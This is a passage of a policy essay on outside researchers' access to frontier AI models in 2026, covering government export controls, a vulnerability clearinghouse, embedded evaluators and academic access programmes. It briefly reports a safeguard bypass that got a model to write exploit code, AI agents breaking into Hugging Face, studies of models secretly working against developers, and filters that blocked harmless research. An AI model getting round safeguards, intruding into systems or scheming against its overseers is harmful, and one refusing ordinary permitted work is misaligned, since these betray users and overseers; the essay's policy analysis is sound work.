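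American state universities face similar restrictions under state laws, which vary considerably. They are often immune from claims for damages in federal courts, and their lawyers commonly accept an indemnity only "to the extent permitted by law". The law may not permit any indemnity. If the university in the example could pay nothing, the developer would bear €600,000 under the single agreement.

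A standard agreement could instead have such universities promise to use security keys, report breaches within 72 hours and cooperate with investigators, and let the broker suspend them if they did not. The broker's insurance would then have to cover the losses. Insurers may be reluctant to price this risk while they have few past losses to study, so a government might have to guarantee part of the cover for the scheme to work.

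International organisations are usually harder to sue because many have legal immunities, like those of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Some accept private arbitration in their commercial contracts, and a treaty-based clearinghouse could do the same. It could also create an ordinary nonprofit company to sign the access agreements and hold the insurance, which would give developers a party they could sue.

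## Governments decide who may use frontier models, 2026

A signed agreement is of little use to researchers if a government forbids the developer to carry it out. In June 2026 the US government imposed such a ban on Anthropic's two newest models, and over the following months it influenced which companies and foreign officials could use other new models.

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), had taken a milder approach. Developers could voluntarily show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" got them, and work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models qualified, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order stated that these provisions did not authorise compulsory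 licensing. But the provisions did not limit the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws to demand a licence.

### The June directive

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

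On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported that Anthropic needed a licence before it could give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world (reprinted by News Times, 2026). The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

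The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, many found the same vulnerabilities and all of them could write the code. This casts doubt on whether the technique gave attackers anything new, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its products back on sale.

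The legal basis was also uncertain. The letter relied on powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

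Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They asked for the evidence, and asked whether other models had the same abilities and who could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

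In return, Anthropic agreed to address security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupted harmless programming work more often.

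### The White House and the lists of recipients

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while these controls were in force. An unnamed source told Axios on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to partners the government had approved (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was limiting the release at the administration's request. It said it had told the government who was taking part, and called the limit a short-term step.

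In July, CNBC reported that this was becoming normal practice. Its article, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two unnamed people who said the administration was dictating which organisations could use the newest models. One said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. An unnamed White House official replied that the government did not approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

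That denial is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's 30 June post, which said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire. OpenAI's statement also confirms that the government influenced at least one release. But the claim about approval of every future partner comes from only one anonymous person. The companies may have formally kept the decision but found it difficult to refuse the government, since they had just seen Anthropic lose two models overnight.

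### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws

The White House launched an AI clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July. One of CNBC's sources said it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models, but the official texts do not give it that role.

Gold Eagle's legal basis is section 2(d) of the June executive order, which told the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The Treasury runs it in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. Open-source software providers also take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Anthropic promised to participate when the June controls ended.

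Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities so that participants do not duplicate work, finds and confirms vulnerabilities, and organises the repairs. If a bank and a water company both used AI to scan the same free software library and found the same flaw, the clearinghouse could confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it was, and help send a patch to everyone who used the library. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking vulnerabilities. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for Gold Eagle in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

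Neither the order nor the announcement lets Gold Eagle give researchers access to a model. The order's operative sections mention researchers only once, in a provision that lets the government share its assessments of models' hacking abilities with them. Another provision directs CISA to help public agencies and organisations such as rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But they would use the models to defend their own systems, not to study how the models behave.

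| | Gold Eagle | Proposed research clearinghouses |
|---|---|---|
| What comes in | Reports of software vulnerabilities | Access to models, granted by developers |
| What goes out | Warnings and patches | Access for vetted researchers |
| What participants examine | Ordinary software, often with AI's help | The AI models themselves |
| Who runs it | The US Treasury, with security agencies | In most plans, an independent or scientific body |

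The political scientist who wants to study flattery would therefore have no reason to apply to Gold Eagle, which could help her only if her university's software had a flaw to fix.

### Britain's month without early access

The UK's AI Security Institute had tested leading companies' models before release under voluntary arrangements. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had skipped this step. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the government to add others.

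On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Both companies declined to comment.

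The American official described this as the policy for "every new frontier model". But Anthropic's statement of 12 June lists the British institute among those that tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so if the policy already existed then, it did not prevent that testing.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately answered Reuters' request for comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic's own statements confirm the June directive, but the evidence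 for the British episode comes from officials' remarks and press reports, because neither government appears to have published the request or its withdrawal.

### Security and its costs

The best argument for government control is that it gives defenders time. A model that can find unknown vulnerabilities is useful to a hospital's security team, but also to a criminal trying to extort money from the hospital. If a few trusted organisations get the model a month early, they can repair some of the flaws before attackers get it. The government may also have intelligence about foreign hackers that no company has. Mayer Brown's lawyers doubted the legal basis of the June letter, but accepted that the models' reported abilities gave the government factual grounds for concern about foreign military intelligence.

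Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the British institute, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. Limiting the number of users leaves fewer accounts to steal, but it does not make a company's servers more secure.

The June directive took Fable and Mythos away from defenders as well. According to the Miami Herald, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing risks.

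Controls on American models also do not restrain foreign ones. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC described as having largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. The R Street Institute objects more broadly that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This argument is more convincing for software that people can copy than for closed models, which run on servers their developers control. Anthropic, for example, disabled both of its models within hours.

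In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel, who also co-wrote the task force's paper on secure access, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving users different levels of access, but she objects to classified thresholds and undisclosed lists of partners. She contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out the Commission's powers. She warns that allies may stop relying on American models, and that each company will have to negotiate with the government alone. Some European lawmakers had already called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch".

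I find a short, published preview period for defenders much easier to justify than a ban based on nationality. Withholding models from the British institute is even harder to justify than such a ban, because its testers might find dangerous faults that American testers missed.

### A broker under somebody else's jurisdiction

An international clearinghouse would depend on the states where the models' developers are based. If one in Geneva had been providing access to Fable 5 on 12 June, all its researchers would have lost the model that night. A treaty might oblige the exporting state to keep access open, but governments would probably insist on a security exception. Even Britain's institute, with its money and expert staff, lost early access, though no legal order is known to have required it.

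EU law could make the conflict worse. If the European Commission demanded access to a model under the AI Act while the US government forbade it, the developer might have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties.

Moving the clearinghouse to the United States would not avoid such a ban, because the June directive also covered foreigners living there. A clearinghouse would know its users' nationalities, so it might have been able to keep serving its American researchers, but that would split many research teams. The clearinghouse would do better to seek a licence in advance for everyone it approved. The exemption of 26 June covered partners' foreign employees, which suggests that the Commerce Department can write such a licence.

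Deeper access would probably be more exposed to export controls. A researcher who only sends prompts can cite the department's old opinions on cloud software, but that defence would be weaker for one who received weights or details of a model's design, since receiving those looks more like a transfer of technology.

A national clearinghouse could also take orders from its own government. Harrington and Vermeulen favoured the US National Science Foundation as a host, but an administration could press this federal agency to exclude foreign applicants or critics of a favoured company. The June executive order creates no rights enforceable in court, so an organisation left off a list of trusted partners could not use the order to challenge the decision. A statute founding a clearinghouse could give rejected applicants a right of appeal, but it would also need to specify when export controls could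 override the clearinghouse's decisions.

The Amazon report raises a different problem. If reporting a flaw can cause everyone to lose access to a model, researchers may hesitate to report what they find, and developers may hesitate to give them access. A clearinghouse could have its own engineers test whether older or freely available models do the same thing, and send that comparison to the government with the report. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a common scale for such findings, which would score how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover.

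A clearinghouse could also limit the damage from a ban by offering models from several developers and countries and by keeping older versions available. The June directive did not affect Anthropic's earlier models, so the political scientist could have continued her study on one of those. Her agreement could also pause the project's 90-day limit during a government suspension, so that she would not lose weeks of research time.

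## Companies open their own access programmes, 2026

While governments were limiting who could use new models, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving more outsiders access. Both agreed to let a few evaluators work inside the company and offered thousands of academics free or discounted use of their products. These programmes do some of what a clearinghouse would do, but the companies run them.

### The September letter

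In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and check whether it kept its safety commitments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, followed on 12 September. He promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

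Altman made his promise after details emerged of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that ordinary outside testing could not have caught that incident. Evaluators usually received a model shortly before its release, but the trouble had begun much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, which nobody can test by prompting the model. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit from this conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

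On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, set out its conditions in a letter. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to have the same systems, data, tools and workspaces as a company's own assessors. They also wanted evaluators to be able to reach the board, publish their results and work without fear of retaliation, and they wanted each company to admit several groups with different specialities. None of the reported conditions would stop a company from choosing its own evaluators.

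### Six evaluators at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees use company equipment in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories defined in advance, and Anthropic itself decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

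The first results came out three weeks later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The arrangement has therefore produced at least one finding that Anthropic would have had little reason to publicise.

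Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions are more serious because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

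METR's previous review had come out on 20 October under older terms. Anthropic could have vetoed all of it but made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Between the two reviews, METR gained access but had to leave evidence out of its published work. Two reviews on different subjects don't establish a pattern, but it would not be surprising if evaluators who saw more confidential information had to leave more out.

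*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges wrote in September, before METR's finding about the warning threshold. That finding counts somewhat against the charge that METR is too close to AI companies to criticise them, but the objection about revocation still stands.

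Financial dependence is a bigger problem with another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it will pay Accenture at least $1 billion over five years, Constantin reports. Anthropic acknowledged that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from governments, but said that neither existed yet.

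### Four pilots at OpenAI

By 22 September OpenAI's promise had become vaguer. OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training and might bring them into its offices for the most sensitive work. It also published seven principles for assessors, including that they give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

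On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's description, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, with the assessors' own announcements.

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
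| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its training, tests and monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect faults such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, their unedited written reasoning and selected tests |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting training | Models' internals |

Goodfire's pilot comes closest to white-box access. But its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though some will be published. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks much like contract work.

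OpenAI chose the groups and must approve each person Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A clearinghouse could usefully require the same record for every project.

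OpenAI's rules on publication are stricter than Anthropic's in some ways. OpenAI can request delays as well as redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes over access and redactions.

Apollo's terms also cover information learned in conversation. If, for example, an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

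In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that all this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx considered interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. This fits Michael Wagner's experience at Meta.

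NPR also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had fired in October, who called the original promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, which supports the critics. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027.

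### Ten thousand seats

The political scientist who wants to study flattery could not apply for any of these pilots, but she might qualify for one of the companies' much larger academic programmes. OpenAI's ChatGPT for Academic Researchers started with 10,000 participants, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted seats for verified scientific research groups.

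These seats are for using a model to do science. A chemist can have it read papers and write software, and the political scientist could have it help with her statistics. She could also run the black-box version of her test. But a seat would not give her the activations she needs, or a guarantee that the model would stay the same until she finished. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* also distinguishes using AI to speed up work from studying AI, and writes that fine-tuning and access to a model's internals matter much more for study.

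Even a chemist may have trouble using an award from an access programme. In *After the Award*, Lavinda found few hidden requirements for applicants' institutions, though she had expected many. She collected 15 programmes, kept the ten that met her criteria, and coded their public documents twice with AI help, without using the results of one pass in the other. Both passes found only three hidden requirements across the ten programmes.

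The documents were much less clear about what happens after an award. Lavinda uses the term "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it. Eight programmes on one pass, and nine on the other, did not establish a clear path from award to intended use without further action by the institution. Seven programmes reported no measure of whether anyone used the access or what resulted from it.

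The figures of eight and nine need care. The passes gave the same code to only five of the ten programmes on this question, and chance alone would have produced agreement on about three. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was therefore low:

κ = (0.50 − 0.31) ÷ (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.28

Most of the codes were also "unclear" or "possible". Only one programme, Anthropic's plan for scientists, received a definite "yes" for a mismatch between award and use, and only in one pass. The finding is good evidence that the documents are vague, but it does not show that most awards go unused.

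Lavinda's own award stalled at her university. Her request to the university covered supervised students and information that was public or otherwise unrestricted, but she had received no reply when she published the paper. The provider could count 25 seats as awarded even though her team had no permission to use them. She recommends that programmes report how many awards lead to use, how long that takes, and whether the work continues after a period such as 90 days. A clearinghouse should report the same figures, because it could otherwise look successful while its researchers were still waiting for approval from their IT departments.

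### The argument for equal access

*Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, argues that outside safety researchers should be able to use the same models as company staff, mainly to speed up their own research. It estimates that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, though this figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. It expects delays to grow as governments become more involved in releases and as more capable models need more vetting.

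The same delay could also become more costly. If models' usefulness grew at a steady exponential rate, outsiders who were three months behind would always be behind by the same factor. The author expects the growth rate itself to rise. In the forecast that the post uses, the best internal model makes software research 2.8 times faster in June 2028, while one from three months earlier makes it about twice as fast. By May 2029 the figures are 1,700 and 84. The insiders' advantage would therefore grow from

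2.8 ÷ 2 = 1.4 to 1,700 ÷ 84 ≈ 20

With a six-month delay, the advantage would grow from about 1.9 to 189. The author concludes that equal access might be worth more than a tenfold increase in outside groups' staff. The author also warns that the table probably overstates the gap, because many outsiders work on subjects where AI helps less, and that the result depends heavily on the forecast. The case for access in 2026 is weaker, since an advantage of 1.4 would hardly justify exposing an unreleased model to many more people.

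The post ranks models that companies never release as the most important cause of the gap, followed by delayed releases. It predicts that safeguards will matter less, but several commenters disagreed. One wrote that Fable's filters often blocked strategy research that involved only reviewing documents and thinking problems through. Another said that Apollo could not use Fable without its restrictions on AI research, whereas OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such filters for an evaluation.

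Some commenters thought evaluators should keep special access quiet so that companies would not get requests from everyone else. Others objected that evaluators who kept quiet could not complain publicly when they lacked the access they needed. A clearinghouse with published rules would make secrecy much less necessary, because a company could refer new applicants to it.

Equal access would still require a different arrangement from the one most clearinghouse proposals describe. Outside safety groups would need high-volume access to the newest model, while a political scientist would need a stable version and access to its internals. A broker could serve both but would have to negotiate for them separately.

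### The case for direct agreements

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to a few expert evaluators, who report their evidence and conclusions. A direct agreement limits the number of people who see the material. It can also be quick. METR published its first assessment from inside Anthropic about two months after Amodei's pledge. European regulators had approved no request for platforms' internal data in almost a year, although a company can admit a partner it already knows much faster than a regulator can vet strangers.

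Direct agreements can cover several developers if the same evaluator signs with each. For its public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR got access to the participating companies' most capable internal models and compared their risks. The companies approved which non-public information the report could include. The AI Evaluator Forum has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions of independent evaluations. It requires a published policy on disclosing flaws. Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, developers get advance warning of security vulnerabilities, including the most severe ways to get around a model's safeguards. The policy treats most problems with a model's behaviour, presumably including flattery, as a separate category.

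| Function of a clearinghouse | Embedded assessors | Companies' academic programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent selection | No; each company chooses | No; each company sets and applies its criteria |
| Appeal | Partial; Transluce can go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | None apparent |
| Common terms | Partial; AEF-1 sets a minimum, but agreements differ | No; terms vary by programme |
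| Depth | Unreleased models, training records and, for Goodfire, internals | Mostly finished products and credits |
| Coverage of developers | Anthropic and OpenAI, under separate agreements | One company per programme |

The embedded assessors have deeper access than most clearinghouse proposals would give an academic, and the academic programmes reach far more people than a new clearinghouse could vet. Under either arrangement, a company can refuse deep access to an outsider whose question it doesn't welcome.

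Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If a public body chose and paid the evaluators, Anthropic could no longer replace a critical one by declining to renew a contract. Researchers who bring their own questions, such as political scientists, would still need somewhere to apply unless the proposal also covered them.
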